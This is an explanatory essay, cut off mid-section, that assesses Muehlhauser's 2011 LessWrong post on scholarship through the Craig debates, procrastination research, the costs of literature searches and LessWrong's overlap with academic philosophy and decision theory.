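# "The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship": Luke Muehlhauser's case for reading the literature first

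## What did the 2011 post argue, and do its examples hold up?

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and AI theorist, launched it in 2009 around the Sequences, a long series of his essays on those subjects. The rationalist community formed among its readers.

Scholarship here means learning what is already known in a field before trying to add to it. It was one of the LessWrong community's ideals before the forum existed. Yudkowsky's 2006 essay "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" describes twelve habits for people who want accurate beliefs, with curiosity first and scholarship eleventh. In the passage on scholarship, which LessWrong's *Scholarship & Learning* page reproduces, he urges readers to "study many sciences" because the gaps between them shrink once a person has learned enough of them. He gives priority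 to fields that bear on reasoning itself, such as probability theory, decision theory and the psychology of bias.

Luke Muehlhauser thought scholarship, the eleventh virtue, got too little praise, even on LessWrong. He posted *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship* there under the name lukeprog in the first week of January 2011. The date was very probably the 5th, since a reader posted a puzzle about one of the books he had recommended at 00:56 UTC on the 6th. Muehlhauser was then an atheist blogger who had written more than a thousand posts. He later ran the Singularity Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit co-founded by Yudkowsky and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that LessWrong was already "pretty damn good at scholarship compared to most communities", but he thought it could do better.

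### Catch up before you speak up

Muehlhauser argued that someone who takes up a question knowing almost nothing about it will probably waste effort trying approaches that have already failed and defending positions that others have already refuted. Reading the literature first avoids this. He compared the existing literature to a road that hundreds of workers have paved through a jungle. A newcomer can take a bus to near the end of the road and start cutting there.

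Muehlhauser argued that original work is useful at the edge of what people know, and that nobody can find that edge without reading the literature. He said he had written almost nothing original on his blog because he first wanted to bring himself and his readers up to date on each debate.

He suggested a question to ask before tackling any serious problem outside one's expertise: "Whose giant shoulders can I stand on, here?" Three steps, he thought, would usually answer it:

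1. Read the Wikipedia article on the subject and glance over its references.
2. Read the article in a specialist encyclopedia. For philosophy that might be the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*.
3. Read or skim an introductory university textbook.

Each step takes more effort than the last, but even from the first a newcomer can learn what specialists call the problem, which is often the hardest thing to guess from outside. None of the steps will bring a reader fully up to date, though. An introductory textbook covers what a field has settled, and current disputes mostly happen elsewhere. To go further, one commenter recommended doctoral dissertations, because candidates usually have to survey the existing work before presenting their own. Another preferred review articles, in which experienced researchers summarise recent developments, and warned that a dissertation three or four years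 old may already be out of date. A third agreed with Muehlhauser but noted that reaching the state of the art in even one subject can take a dauntingly long time.

### Ehrman and the probability of miracles

Muehlhauser took his two main examples from debates with William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher and practised public debater. Craig debated Bart Ehrman, a historian of early Christianity at the University of North Carolina, at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts on 28 March 2006. They argued over whether historical evidence could ever show that Jesus rose from the dead (Craig and Ehrman, 2006, *Is There Historical Evidence for the Resurrection of Jesus?*).

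Ehrman's main argument was that historians can only establish what probably happened, and a miracle is by definition the least probable thing that could have happened. Therefore, he argued, no historian can conclude that a miracle probably happened, however good the sources are.

Craig replied with slides of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write $M$ for the miracle and $T$ for the testimony that it happened. The theorem gives the probability of the miracle once the testimony is in:

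$$P(M \mid T) = \frac{P(M)\,P(T \mid M)}{P(M)\,P(T \mid M) + P(\text{not-}M)\,P(T \mid \text{not-}M)}$$

$P(M)$ is the prior, the probability of the miracle before anyone has testified. $P(T \mid M)$ is the chance of getting this testimony if the miracle happened, and $P(T \mid \text{not-}M)$ is the chance of getting it through lies or honest mistakes if it didn't. The left side is the posterior. Craig complained that Ehrman had relied on the tiny prior without considering how likely the testimony was in either case.

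An example with invented numbers shows why that is a mistake. Suppose the prior is one in a million, and the chance of the testimony if the miracle happened is 0.9. The top of the fraction is then 0.0000009. If the chance of false testimony of this kind is 1 in 10,000, the bottom is about 0.0001009 and the posterior is about 1%. With the same prior but a chance of false testimony of only 1 in 10 million, the bottom is about 0.000001 and the posterior is 90%.

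| Prior chance of the miracle | Chance of the testimony without a miracle | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | about 90% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | about 0.09% |

So Craig was right on the logic. A low prior does not settle the matter by itself, because an event can be very improbable before the evidence is considered and probable afterward.

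The last row shows how little this helps the case for the resurrection. It uses a prior of one in ten billion, Ehrman's offhand figure for a person walking on water, and even extremely reliable testimony then leaves the miracle with less than one chance in a thousand. Craig told the audience that the posterior approaches certainty as the second term in the denominator approaches zero. That is true, but the term has to be small *compared with the first one*, which is itself minute if the prior is. The result depends on the inputs, and Craig supplied none. When a questioner asked for his numbers, he cited the philosopher Richard Swinburne's estimate of 0.97, said that he did not argue for the resurrection this way himself, and called the prior "inscrutable". If the prior is inscrutable, Ehrman cannot call the resurrection improbable, but no one can get a high posterior from the formula either.

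Craig also put the empty tomb and the appearances of Jesus into the formula as established facts, but Ehrman disputed them, arguing that the Gospel writers worked 35 to 65 years after the crucifixion from stories that had changed in the retelling. If the evidence is only that such stories exist, it is much easier to explain without a miracle.

Muehlhauser's claim that Ehrman "failed to respond" is a little too harsh. Ehrman joked that a mathematical proof of God was not going to change his mind, and said later that an academic audience would howl this kind of talk off the stage. But he also told Craig to "plug in other historical options", which was the start of a good answer. He had offered a story in which two relatives of Jesus move the body by night, soldiers kill them, and the empty tomb sets off rumours and visions. He did not believe this story, but the argument did not require him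 to. If the story explains the evidence about as well as the resurrection does, their relative probability depends only on their priors. If the story's prior is one in a million and the resurrection's is one in ten billion, the story is 10,000 times more probable. Craig objected that the relatives had no motive and that a theft would not explain the appearances, so the comparison was open to dispute, but it was the relevant one to argue about. Ehrman never connected it to the formula on the screen.

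He also denied that his argument was David Hume's, saying that Hume had asked whether miracles can happen at all. Craig answered that Hume was concerned with identifying miracles. Craig's reading was more accurate, since Hume's essay "Of Miracles" is about whether testimony could ever be strong enough to establish that one occurred.

The example therefore holds up pretty well. According to Muehlhauser, philosophers had been using Bayes' theorem to work on Hume's argument for two decades, and the correct reply to Craig was in 44 pages of J. H. Sobel's *Logic and Theism*. Ehrman went into the debate without either. He has since written on his blog that Craig presumably thinks he won, and added, "Maybe he did!" But Ehrman is an odd example of Muehlhauser's opening complaint, that *lay* atheists write refutations without doing any research. He was an agnostic who had written nineteen books and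 spent 25 years on the ancient sources, and the reading he lacked was in somebody else's field. That arguably makes the example more useful, since an expert has less reason than a beginner to suspect he has missed a literature.

### Hitchens and the designer's designer

The Hitchens example is weaker. *Does God Exist?* (Craig and Hitchens, 2009) was a debate held on 4 April 2009 before nearly 3,000 people at Biola University, a Christian university in California. Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who wrote *God Is Not Great*, asked "Who designed the designer?" and warned that the question leads to an infinite regress.

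Muehlhauser called this an elementary misunderstanding of how explanation works. Any explanation invites another "why?". If a physicist uses quarks to explain what happens inside atoms, somebody can always ask what explains the quarks, but that doesn't make the explanation any worse. The same objection would rule out every successful scientific theory, so it cannot be a good objection to God.

Several commenters thought Muehlhauser's criticism of Hitchens was misplaced. Believers who argue from design assume that something as intricate as the living world must have had a designer. That designer would presumably be intricate too, and so would need a designer of its own. On this reading, Hitchens was applying his opponents' own premise to their conclusion, not demanding an explanation for everything. timtyler argued that complexity has to come from something simpler at some stage, so it might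 as well do so before the first god. Polymeron said that defenders of intelligent design have a rule that everything must have one particular kind of explanation, while scientists have no such rule.

Muehlhauser replied that this was a fine argument but that Hitchens hadn't made it. Hitchens had not mentioned complexity, he said, and if he had meant it, he could have said so in his rebuttals, after Craig gave the same answer Muehlhauser was now giving. Kaj_Sotala, another commenter, answered that most people hear the question in its sensible form, and that an example is bad if it makes readers rush to defend Hitchens, whatever he meant.

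The transcript supports the commenters. Muehlhauser quoted Hitchens with an ellipsis, and the missing words are "with the presumption of a god and a designer and an originator". Hitchens was attacking Craig's claim that a designer had fine-tuned the universe for life, and he tied the regress to that presumption. The answer that Muehlhauser credited to Craig also doesn't appear in Craig's two rebuttals or his closing speech. Craig discussed whether God had worked with pre-existing material, but not who designed the designer. If he gave the answer that evening, he gave it in the question period, when Hitchens had no rebuttals left, so the silence in Hitchens's rebuttals shows very little. Craig does address the question in *Who Designed the Designer?*, where he picks it out as the most obviously false step in an argument by Richard Dawkins.

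Muehlhauser was still right that Hitchens left out the crucial step in his argument, one he badly needed against Craig. Craig's cosmological argument has the premise that whatever *begins to exist* has a cause, which exempts a God who never began. His fine-tuning argument rules out necessity and chance until only design remains. Neither argument claims that everything intricate needs a designer, so for the regress to count against them, Hitchens would have had to argue that a mind capable of designing a universe needs explaining at least as much as the universe does. Some theists reply that God is perfectly simple. A character in Philosophy Now's *Mink and Braces Accidental Conference On The Design Argument* answers that if this simple substance supports an intricate and powerful mind, the regress returns one step further back.

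Hitchens did none of this, although he had read at least some of Craig's work and quoted passages about the Holy Spirit to him. He barely addressed the premises of Craig's main arguments, which Craig had put in the audience's programme, and Craig kept pointing this out. Christianity Today reported that week that Craig had even warned Hitchens at an earlier event to come better prepared. It also quoted the Biola professor Doug Geivett, who was not a neutral judge, as saying that the debate had exposed "a difference in preparation". The debate does therefore contain a decent example of neglected scholarship, but Muehlhauser chose a different moment from it.

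Both stories are also limited because they are about debates. Muehlhauser's argument concerns people who waste time on dead ends, but neither Ehrman nor Hitchens did that. They looked unprepared on stage, where, as one commenter remarked, an opponent can always produce a fact that nobody else has to hand. Another wrote that scholarship is mainly useful for finding the right thing to argue for, and that winning is secondary. The examples closer to that purpose came from LessWrong itself. One was a recent post by Yudkowsky on procrastination, which he had based on introspection without surveying the research. Commenters disputed whether that research was any good.

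### A field that LessWrong had not heard of

The other was formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief, evidence and choice with mathematical tools. Its practitioners ask, for instance, whether a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, and how far the evidence determines them. They also debate the foundations of statistics, game theory and decision theory. These were central topics on LessWrong, but Muehlhauser wrote that most of its readers had never heard of the field. He named two books they could start with, Jon Williamson's *In Defense of Objective Bayesianism* and *Bayesian Epistemology* by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann.

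He based this only on his own experience, so the "most" is best treated as an impression. The replies fit it reasonably well. One reader looked up the books, found them expensive and unreviewed, and searched the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* for the three authors' names instead. The search produced a ranked reading list with "Bayesian Epistemology" at the top, so the reader had carried out Muehlhauser's second step in the comment thread. Another reader, with some training in philosophy, agreed that people on the forum seemed unfamiliar with the problems that academics in the field consider open, and a long quarrel over decision theory followed.

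If the charge is right, it is more serious than Ehrman or Hitchens losing a debate, because a forum that works for years on questions without knowing that an academic field also studies them may be redoing much of that field's work.

Muehlhauser later wrote several posts of the kind he was asking for, including "How to Beat Procrastination" (February 2011, 289 points) and "Scholarship: How to Do It Efficiently" (May 2011, 248 points). About eighty later posts and comments link to *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship*. One is the May 2022 results post of the First Decade Review, a retrospective by LessWrong's sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum. Others are more casual, including LessWrong comments from February, June and August 2025.

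## When is reading the literature first worth the cost?

Procrastination is the best test of the advice in *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship*, because Muehlhauser later read the literature on it himself and psychologists have kept testing what he found.

Yudkowsky had posted his own theory of procrastination a few days earlier, in *Working hurts less than procrastinating, we fear the twinge of starting*. He observed that being in the middle of a task usually hurts less than being in the middle of avoiding it, so he thought people were probably avoiding the decision to start rather than the work itself. To start, someone reading a random article online has to give up a small stream of enjoyment and exert self-control, both of which are unpleasant within seconds. He explained the rest by hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to weigh good and bad outcomes in inverse proportion to how far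 off they are. A slight pain now can then outweigh a larger one five minutes away.

His evidence was his own experience, and commenters reported quite different ones. One reader argued that if small immediate pains are so hard to override, people should also struggle to get into a cold swimming pool, and this reader thought they didn't. Others replied that they stand at the edge for a long time. Two programmers said they usually stall because something is wrong with their plan, and one added that they would have thrown away any code written sooner.

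### A chapter with no experiments in it

Muehlhauser wanted Yudkowsky to start from the research, and linked to a chapter of the online book *Psychological Self-Help*. A commenter read it and found casual surveys and vague categories, such as "relaxed" and "tense-afraid" procrastinators. The commenter contrasted this with a biologist's description of a new frog, which gives enough detail for anyone to go to Costa Rica and check. Muehlhauser asked whether Yudkowsky's post was more useful than the controlled experiments in the book. The commenter couldn't find any, and Muehlhauser conceded that the chapter had none, although other parts of the book mentioned a few. Another commenter pointed out that the chapter was about people who dislike their chores, while Yudkowsky was trying to explain why he put off work he didn't dislike.

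So Muehlhauser had told Yudkowsky to read first and then sent him to a poor source. This shows that a newcomer can easily choose the wrong source, a problem that Muehlhauser's image of a bus on a paved road leaves out, though it doesn't refute his advice.

Muehlhauser soon did better. Wikipedia, the first of his three recommended steps, didn't help much, but the ninth result in a Google Scholar search was a review by Piers Steel, a researcher at the University of Calgary. The review, *The Nature of Procrastination* (2007), pooled 691 correlations from 216 separate works. Muehlhauser based *How to Beat Procrastination* (February 2011) on it and Steel's later book.

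### Steel's equation

Steel assumes that people do whatever has the highest utility for them at the moment. In Muehlhauser's version, their motivation to do a task is:

$$\text{Motivation} = \frac{\text{Expectancy} \times \text{Value}}{\text{Impulsiveness} \times \text{Delay}}$$

Expectancy is how likely the person thinks success is. Value covers how pleasant the task is and how good its results are. Delay is the time until the reward arrives, and impulsiveness is how strongly delay reduces the person's motivation. As written, the equation makes motivation approach infinity as delay approaches zero, so the full theory adds a constant to the denominator. *Examining Procrastination Across Multiple Goal Stages* (Steel, Svartdal and colleagues, 2018) uses 1, which makes the denominator 1 + impulsiveness × delay.

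An example with invented numbers shows how this produces procrastination. A student has 90 days to write an essay. She values a good grade at 100 and thinks she has a 0.8 chance of getting one, and her impulsiveness is 0.1 per day. Her motivation to write on the first day is (100 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.1 × 90) = 8. Seeing her friends is worth 20 and is always available immediately, so she does that instead. Her motivation to write doesn't reach 20 until 30 days are left, when it is 80 / (1 + 0.1 × 30) = 20.

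| Student | Expectancy | Value | Impulsiveness (per day) | Days left when writing catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8 | 100 | 0.1 | 30 |
| More impulsive | 0.8 | 100 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Less confident | 0.4 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Both | 0.4 | 100 | 0.3 | about 3 |

Steel's example is a student called Thomas Delay, who gets an essay on 15 September and starts work on 3 December, 12 days before it is due. Muehlhauser concluded that since people can rarely change the delay, they should work on the other three terms. They can build confidence through a series of small successes, make the task more enjoyable, or cut off temptations in advance by unplugging the router.

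### Was Yudkowsky wrong?

Steel found that procrastination had an average correlation of 0.41 with impulsiveness, 0.40 with finding a task unpleasant and −0.38 with confidence in one's own abilities. These correlations are moderate, since a correlation of 0.4 means that one variable accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. Perfectionism, which many people would blame, had almost no correlation with procrastination (−0.03). Muehlhauser couldn't have learned this by introspection, but he found it by reading one article.

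In a footnote, Muehlhauser cited the correlation between disliking tasks and putting them off, and said that Yudkowsky's theory might be true of Yudkowsky but not of most people. That is a fair reply to a claim about everyone, but perhaps people put off tasks they dislike because those tasks are the most painful to *start*. We can't tell from the correlation whether people are avoiding the task itself or the pain of starting it.

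Both theories also rely on hyperbolic discounting. Steel applies it to a reward weeks away, and Yudkowsky to a cost seconds away. Muehlhauser mentions in passing that the economist George Akerlof pointed out in 1991 that people give present costs too much weight compared with future ones. Akerlof therefore had most of Yudkowsky's idea twenty years earlier. Yudkowsky added that the cost might be the mental act of deciding, and he could have started from Akerlof's point if he had known about it.

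Later research gives Steel's equation some support, but not enough to justify Muehlhauser's statement that it "accounts for every major finding on procrastination". Steel and colleagues followed students over time and found that they worked more as the deadline approached, roughly along the curve the equation predicts, and that the curve was steeper for self-described procrastinators. Procrastinators intended to do as much work as other students but failed to follow through. Steel was testing his own theory, though, and other theories also predict a rush before a deadline.

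The more direct question is whether people who discount future rewards heavily also procrastinate more. Zhang and Ma (2024) report in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* that two of the three earlier studies found no correlation, and the third found one only when finishing early earned a bonus. They studied psychology students at New York University who had to take part in seven hours of research over a 109-day semester, and estimated each student's discount rate from choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. Among 84 students, the discount rate had a correlation of 0.28 with the average day on which they did the work. Its correlations with the day they finished and with their scores on a procrastination questionnaire were both 0.21, just short of statistical significance. The effect is therefore probably real but small, with discount rates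 accounting for about 8% of the variation in the average day of work.

A French experiment supports a view closer to Yudkowsky's. Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, measured separately how much delay makes rewards and efforts seem smaller. They also gave their 51 volunteers ten administrative forms to return within 30 days or lose their payment for the study. The volunteers who put off the forms were those to whom *effort* seemed much smaller when it was further off. How much delay shrank rewards for them did not predict procrastination. Steel's equation cannot express this difference because it uses one impulsiveness term for everything. Yudkowsky was right to look at what deters people in the moment, although in this experiment that was the effort of the task and not a twinge at the start.

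The newest evidence favours the value term. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating task-outcome value to mitigate real-world procrastination via noninvasive brain stimulation*, gave 46 chronic procrastinators seven sessions of real or sham electrical stimulation over a brain region involved in self-control. The average procrastination rate fell from 43% to zero with real stimulation and from 46% to 33% with the sham. The improvement was accompanied by a rise in how much people valued finishing, and was not explained by a drop in how unpleasant they found the task. But participants reported their own progress, and a fall to exactly zero in a group of 23 needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

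Reading the literature first was clearly worth it in this case. It gave Muehlhauser a rough ranking of causes and some methods to try, though not a settled theory. Yudkowsky's guess still had some value.

### Counting the hours

Procrastination was also a lucky case, as Muehlhauser explained in *Costs and Benefits of Scholarship* (March 2011). He had just spent about 40 hours finding, obtaining and reading or skimming about 90% of the literature on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, though the field was small and recent. An older field would take far longer. He got almost nothing on the neuroscience of desire from Wikipedia, Google Scholar or the index of a large textbook, and he warned readers to expect a long "literature slog".

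Muehlhauser did not argue that scholarship is "always or even usually" the sensible way to make progress on a problem. Reading takes time and money, it can be a form of procrastination, and he thought some fields leave their students with worse judgement than they started with. He added two benefits to those in his January post: specialists are more likely to listen to someone who knows their literature, and reading several authors protects a newcomer from believing everything the first impressive one wrote.

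Suppose that searching the literature takes $R$ hours, solving the problem alone takes $W$ hours, and the chance that the literature contains the answer is $p$. Someone who reads first spends $R + (1-p)W$ hours on average, so reading first saves time whenever $pW > R$. Spending three hours on a review article before a 40-hour project saves time on average if the chance of finding the answer is above 7.5%. A 40-hour survey before a 100-hour project needs a chance above 40%. This calculation leaves out partial answers, which favour reading first, and what people learn by working alone, which favours starting on the problem directly. Still, Muehlhauser's advice to begin with an encyclopedia article is much easier to defend than a rule of reading the whole field, because an article takes little time and helps the reader judge whether a longer search is worthwhile.

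### Finding the right word

The other way to make reading the literature first more worthwhile is to read faster. In *Scholarship* (May 2011), Muehlhauser recommended starting with review articles from the past five years, or preferably an edited volume of them, since a book by one author gives only one view of the field. A recent textbook is enough for basic questions. From these the reader learns the terms, the open problems and the names of the main researchers. The reader turns to individual papers only afterwards, and reads mostly their abstracts, because this stage can take too long. He also suggested emailing researchers with one or two very specific questions about their recent work.

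Muehlhauser's worst delays came when he didn't know what to search for. It took him a while to discover that researchers call the neuroscience of emotion *affective neuroscience*. He read up on it and learned a lot about pleasure but little about desire. Then he realised that he was interested in how desire drives choices under uncertainty, which belongs to a different field, *neuroeconomics*. He also spent months looking for research on self-help before he found that professionals call it the *psychology of adjustment*.

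Muehlhauser introduced himself in this post as someone who "now consumes whole fields of knowledge in mere weeks". A commenter who had been teaching himself subjects for more than ten years objected strongly. Mathematics had taken him nearly two years of rigorous study, and antenna design alone more than six months. He suggested downloading a university's postgraduate exam, and said that anyone who couldn't answer half of it hadn't mastered the subject. Muehlhauser replied that he had only meant understanding a field well enough to get the information he wanted, not mastering it, which for most fields wasn't worth his time.

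### Bad fields, solved problems and ruts

That reply is reasonable for someone who wants to summarise a field, but less reassuring for someone who has to judge whether the field is any good. Muehlhauser himself warned that a good edited volume is no protection if the whole field is misguided, and gave machine ethics and mainstream philosophy as examples. A commenter on his March post explained that outsiders find this hard to detect because the leading authors in an unsound field are still intelligent and good at writing and arguing. A newcomer therefore meets excellent arguments for false conclusions. The same commenter had proposed some warning signs, such as a shortage of worthwhile problems still within reach, or a subject on which people have strong ideological views.

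Readers of the January post suggested a cruder test, which is whether someone can get good grades in a field after only skimming the material. One reader, who wrote essays for rich students for extra money, said he had done this for about fifty papers, mostly in the softer subjects, and received a single B. Another proposed that any field where this works has little to teach. A third objected that a layperson could also write a passable undergraduate literature review in a hard science, so the results may only reflect how universities set and grade essays.

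The objection is serious, but it also applies to thinking a problem through on your own, since people are not very good at telling whether their own ideas are sound. Outsiders can also sometimes judge the work for themselves. The commenter who rejected the chapter on procrastination did so by reading it and asking what anyone had measured.

Another reader pointed out that working on a problem builds skill and familiarity with useful methods even if someone else has already solved it. This is true, but textbook exercises offer the same benefit with an answer to check against. A different commenter noted that working on solved problems in public also has a drawback, because experts who keep hearing uninformed opinions about their subject stop listening.

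Early reading may also trap newcomers in a field's assumptions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, remarked that people who have worked on a problem for months get into ruts, and that a newcomer will sometimes see the answer straight away. But Shannon's newcomer is joining people who know the problem well enough to recognise the answer, and somebody working alone has no one to do that. Thinking about the problem for a few hours before opening the first review article would keep most of the benefit of a fresh look and delay the reading very little.

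### Studying, citing and rebutting

In March 2011 Muehlhauser also posted an overview of machine ethics, in which he complained that LessWrong took little interest in academic work on its own central topics and rarely cited it. One reader replied that he was running together three activities:

- *studying* a literature, which is what Yudkowsky had called a virtue;
- *citing* it after deciding that nobody in it has the right approach;
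- *rebutting* the approaches that seem wrong.

The reader thought writers cite sources mostly to get an audience to take them seriously, and don't need to if the audience already does. A rebuttal is worth writing only if it takes little effort or the people it persuades are likely to help. So a shortage of footnotes on LessWrong might reflect a sensible use of time rather than ignorance.

This is a good distinction to draw before accusing a writer of reinvention, because a missing citation doesn't prove that the writer never read the work. But citations help readers as well as impress them. As another commenter answered, a reader who wants to check an argument that has no references must find all the relevant literature from scratch. That takes each careful reader longer than the few minutes the writer saved by leaving the references out.

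Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, went further in 2023 and questioned how much studying anyone needs to do. He argued that studying earlier thinkers takes time away from trying to work out the answer, and that it would be "nuts" to insist that people finish all the reading before they start thinking. He often just starts working on a problem, assuming that he is probably reinventing something. He sees no harm in this, and is grateful if someone then posts the earlier work in the comments.

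Byrnes is right that the best mixture is rarely all reading. But his method depends on readers who know the earlier work and will mention it. If Muehlhauser was right that most LessWrong readers in 2011 had never heard of formal epistemology, few could have done this for a post about belief or decision theory, and its author would have taken their silence as a sign that the idea was new.

### Letting a machine search

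AI search tools lower $R$. They should help most with the problem that took Muehlhauser months, finding the terms specialists use, because a user can describe a question in ordinary language. In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that he marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. People at OpenAI had mistaken a good literature search for new mathematics, and Weil deleted the post.

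A model's accuracy depends heavily on whether it looks papers up. In a 2026 Nature paper on OpenScholar, their literature-search system, Akari Asai and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made up 78–90% of its citations when it worked from memory. OpenScholar, which retrieves papers before it answers, cited about as accurately as human experts. So the tools save a lot of searching, but a user still has to open the papers.

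That was good advice before language models too. Steel warns his readers not to look for a 1971 history of procrastination that an earlier author had cited. The book was a joke about an unfinished work on procrastination, which a researcher learned only by writing to its supposed author and his publisher.

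## Did LessWrong rediscover academic philosophy, decision theory and probability theory?

People who accuse LessWrong of reinventing academic work may mean any of three things:

- *Independent rediscovery*: a writer reaches a known result without having met the earlier work.
- *Renaming*: a writer gives a new term to an idea that already has an established one.
- *Failure to cite*: a writer doesn't mention the earlier work, whether or not they know of it.

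New names and missing citations waste readers' time, because readers who don't know the usual term can't look up earlier work on the idea. Rediscovery mostly wastes the writer's own time, and it is much harder to prove because a critic has to find out what the writer had read.

"Conservation of expected evidence", the title of one of Yudkowsky's essays, is probably a case of renaming. The idea is that a person's present confidence in a hypothesis $H$ must equal the average of the confidence they expect to have after looking for some evidence $E$:

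$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not-}E)\,P(H \mid \text{not-}E)$$

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease. A test has a 25% chance of coming back positive, which would raise the chance of disease to 68%. A negative result must then lower it to 4%, because 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.20. This constraint follows from the axioms of probability, and economists teach a more general version as the law of iterated expectations.

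The example comes from a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where users tried to catalogue the community's ideas alongside their academic counterparts. One user complained that Yudkowsky's essay never mentions the law. Another was sure that nobody on LessWrong had worked out the theorem from scratch, and that only the name was new. Someone also wrongly listed the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests a person takes into account, as one of the community's ideas, because it resembled several frameworks in psychology. The philosopher Peter Singer coined the term in 1981, and other philosophers have used it since.

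### Quine's naturalism

Muehlhauser made the broadest comparison in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (March 2011). He argued that LessWrong's usual positions had been standard for half a century in a movement that began with the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine thought philosophy was continuous with science and had no special source of insight. He proposed making the theory of knowledge a branch of psychology that studies how people's senses and brains produce beliefs. Like Yudkowsky, he rejected libertarian free will, the idea that people can make choices that earlier causes don't fully determine. Both also preferred to dissolve or reframe old philosophical questions rather than answer them as they stood.

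Yudkowsky had written that he had never heard of any "centralized repository" of this kind of philosophy. Muehlhauser answered that hundreds of philosophers were doing it. He did not want people to read Quine, though, and thought they would learn far more from statistics, AI and cognitive science.

Yudkowsky was "highly skeptical". He had rejected libertarian free will at about fourteen and considered this as basic as grade-school arithmetic, so he thought agreeing with Quine about it proved very little. He thought the hard part was working out which brain processes make people feel they have that kind of free will. He had seen such an explanation only in the work of Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, and had heard that the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered one too.

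He also denied taking his views on ethics from philosophers. He said he had "invented the relevant positions" when he needed them for his theory of safe AI, and had then searched online for the nearest philosophical equivalent. He wrote that the philosophers' versions were never quite right for his purpose, and that reinventing a simple idea can take less work than finding and adapting an existing one.

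This policy is sensible for simple ideas, but one reader fairly asked which philosophers Yudkowsky had studied before deciding that their versions were defective, and what exactly was wrong with them. Someone who has only looked up the nearest equivalent can't rule out that others have usefully improved it or found a fatal objection to it.

Muehlhauser considered the disagreement resolved. He and Yudkowsky agreed that philosophy is sometimes useful, that philosophers' vocabulary sometimes helps, and that reinventing an idea sometimes takes less effort than finding it in the literature. Muehlhauser also accepted Yudkowsky's account of how he had reached his views. But Yudkowsky flatly denied that LessWrong was a branch of mainstream philosophy, while Muehlhauser saw it as part of a broadly Quinean movement, though he had little interest in arguing about the label.

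It is hard to say how independently Yudkowsky developed his ideas. He acknowledged debts to Alfred Tarski on truth, Charles Peirce on connecting beliefs to experience, and Alfred Korzybski on language. Dennett, whose ideas have spread widely, was Quine's student. One commenter pointed out that people absorb ideas from their culture without knowing where they came from. Yudkowsky could therefore have worked everything out for himself, as he said he did, from assumptions that Quine had helped make common.

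### What the 2012 list can tell us

In *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (September 2012), Muehlhauser worked through the Sequences essay by essay. He worried that readers would think LessWrong's views both more eccentric and more original than they were, and that they would have trouble finding the related research. He sorted the essays by how likely a reader was to miss the connection. Some of his entries are:

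| Connection to earlier work | Subject of the essays | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Evolution, Bayes' theorem, cognitive biases | Textbooks; Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists |
| Less obvious | Free will | Compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine every choice |
| Less obvious | What moral claims mean | The philosophers Frank Jackson and Peter Railton |
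| Probably unknown to Yudkowsky when he wrote | Timeless decision theory | The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn |
| Probably unknown to Yudkowsky when he wrote | How to judge a scientific explanation | Bayesian epistemology |

Only the last two rows are good candidates for independent rediscovery. Yudkowsky's essays on evolution and bias explain textbook material to a general audience, and popular explanations aren't expected to be new.

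Muehlhauser later added of the Sequences that "probably most of their content is original". When a commenter asked which parts he had failed to find in earlier work, he said that he hadn't looked very hard and had just picked from literature he already knew. Neither his list nor his remark therefore measures how original the Sequences are. A proper search might have found many more precedents, or shown that the essays he left out were new.

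The same commenter corrected some of the entries, and another reader, Thrasymachus, raised a different problem. He accused LessWrong of treating disputed positions as obviously right, with compatibilism as his main example. Only a slim majority of philosophers accept it, and he thought hardly any of them would call free will a solved problem. He couldn't find any discussion on LessWrong of the usual objections. He wrote that either LessWrong's readers had seen something a large minority of specialists had missed, or they knew too little to see why their answer wasn't decisive.

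His opponent replied that he had worked out compatibilism in junior high school, and that more than 80% of philosophers reject libertarian free will. He also distrusted philosophers' judgement because so many of them give what he considered the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem. The 80% figure is relevant, but it counts against only one alternative to compatibilism, since some philosophers think there is no free will at all. Thrasymachus had the better argument, and it explains why citations matter even when the writer is right. A reader who follows a reference to the academic debate will also find the objections. Muehlhauser noted that Yudkowsky's theory of ethics faces some of the same criticisms as Jackson's and Railton's.

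### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the best test of the rediscovery charge because LessWrong's contributors wanted to add something new there. Much of their work starts from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which a player can take either an opaque box, B, or both B and a transparent box, A, which contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already set up the boxes and left. B contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only B, and is empty otherwise.

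An *evidential* decision theorist asks what each choice would indicate about the outcome. The expected winnings, given each choice, are:

- B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So the evidential theorist takes only B. A *causal* decision theorist asks what each choice would cause. The player can no longer change what is in B. If the chance that it is full is $p$, taking B alone is worth $1,000,000p$ dollars, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever $p$ is. The causal theorist therefore takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000.

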